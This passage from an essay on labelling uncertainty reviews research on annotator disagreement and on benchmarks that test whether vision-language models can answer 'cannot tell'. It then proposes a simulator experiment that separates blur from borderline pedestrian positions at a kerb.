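The pair method treats the labels as final, but labellers who disagree can also talk to each other. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) studied such discussions in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, with 316 people recruited on Amazon's crowdsourcing site for two tasks. One was to judge whether a product review was sarcastic, using 40 reviews on which earlier labellers had split three to two. The other, which came with written definitions, was to judge whether a sentence expressed a relation between a person and a place, such as having lived there.

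After labelling alone, people joined groups of three in which one person disagreed with the other two. They discussed the case by text in two rounds, then each privately chose one of the two labels or "irresolvable". The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone remaining in the group chose the same label. They analysed 308 groups, about a third of which had lost a member, leaving one person on each side.

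Participants also chose the causes of their disagreement from a list. Before the discussion, 49% of participants in the relation task expected missing context to be a cause, compared with 4% in the sarcasm task. After the discussion, they gave these answers.

| Cause chosen after discussion | Relation task | Sarcasm task | Odds of resolving the case if everyone in the group chose this cause, compared with nobody |
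|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy definition | 28% | 43% | About a quarter |
| Contradictory evidence | 11% | 23% | About a quarter |
| Missing context | 24% | 4% | No effect in the fitted model |

The odds come from Schaekermann and colleagues' statistical model, which holds its other factors constant. The odds were lowest, at about a ninth, when everyone said the answer depended on personal taste. Among resolved cases with a known right answer, groups that blamed missing context were more likely to have settled on that answer.

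This is roughly what we would expect if missing context marks unknown cases and fuzzy definitions mark borderline ones. But people named the causes after the discussion, so groups that had failed to agree may have blamed the definition because they had failed. Task type also had no significant effect on whether a group resolved its case, although one might expect more agreement on the well-defined task.

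Discussion did not supply the missing context either. The instructions for the relation task told people not to make inferences from absent information, so a reminder of the rule could settle a case without anyone learning where the person had lived. One participant said that the definition of "lived in" had "made the answer clear". The rule works like the closed-world assumption and is harmless for labelling sentences.

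Discussion improved accuracy on the 25 sentences with known answers. Simply reconsidering a label, or doing so after seeing how others had voted, brought no detectable improvement, though only about 25 people took part in each of those comparisons. The study covered short texts, two labels and very small groups, so its figures may not apply to images of kerbs.

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, built a labelling process around a similar distinction. Their tool scores each case separately for ambiguity and disagreement. They collect more context for cases with high ambiguity, while labellers discuss cases with high disagreement and write new guidelines. A road team would similarly fetch footage from another camera for an ambiguous case, and decide where the kerb line is when labellers disagree.

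### Models that can answer "cannot tell"

Vision-language models answer questions about images in ordinary language, so an engineer can offer "cannot tell" as a possible answer. Several recent benchmarks test whether models use it properly.

*Dr. No* (2026) describes how two benchmarks create unanswerable questions. UNK-VQA replaces a noun in an ordinary question, alters an attribute, or pairs the question with the wrong scene. MM-UPD pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version, for instance by deleting the correct option or asking about something that doesn't fit the image. MM-UPD's strictest measure gives credit only if the model answers the solvable version correctly and declines to answer the unsolvable one.

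The strict measure is needed because a model can score well on unanswerable questions by rejecting everything. *VisionTrap* (2025) found that LLaVA correctly rejected 96.7% of unanswerable questions but also labelled almost all of 1,000 ordinary questions as unanswerable.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) separates two abilities that earlier tests had mixed. A model may correctly judge that a question is unanswerable when asked whether it can be answered, yet make up an answer when asked the question directly. A monitor would need the model to decline without a hint. The paper also warns about shortcuts in the tests. One benchmark made questions about tables unanswerable by blanking out cells, and a simple classifier that saw the image but not the question identified them with over 99% accuracy. It could have done this by detecting blank cells, whether or not they mattered to the question.

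None of these constructions produces a borderline case. The questions are unanswerable because the evidence is absent or the question doesn't fit, so a high score is no evidence about how a model would handle the woman at the kerb. "Cannot tell" would also be a misleading answer about her, as "I don't know" was about Dorr's glass. An engineer could offer "the image doesn't show this" and "the image shows this, and it is a borderline case" as separate options, but to score the answers, the engineer would need images for which the right option was already known.

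### Varying the view and the position separately

A driving simulator could produce such images. The team would place a virtual pedestrian at many positions between the shop fronts and the middle of the lane, and render each position at every level of blur. One group of labellers would see only the sharp images, and how evenly their answers split would measure how close each position is to the boundary of the concept. A second group would see only the blurred images. Both groups would answer the same question about the same positions, so any difference between their answers would measure the effect of the information lost to blur.

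A monitor that handled both sources of doubt correctly would return these possible-status sets.

| Position | Sharp image | Heavily blurred image |
|---|---|---|
| Middle of the lane | {true} | {false, borderline, true} |
| Astride the kerb | {borderline} | {false, borderline, true} |

The two blurred images should get the same set, because the blur hides which position the person is in. A classifier that reported only entropy could give similarly high values for three of the four images, and would fail the test. The team should also use kinds of blur that the classifier never trained on, or the classifier may just learn to recognise one filter, as with the blank cells. Adding costumes missing from the training set would test for unfamiliarity at the same time.

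None of the classifier experiments described above varied the view and the closeness to the boundary independently. Mukhoti and colleagues varied ambiguity and familiarity, but all their digits were sharp. Mucsányi and colleagues tested corrupted photographs and disputed photographs in separate tasks. Johnson and colleagues came closest with the harder version of their task, but they added categories and scrambled pixels at the same time, so their results don't show how either change alone affects the estimates.
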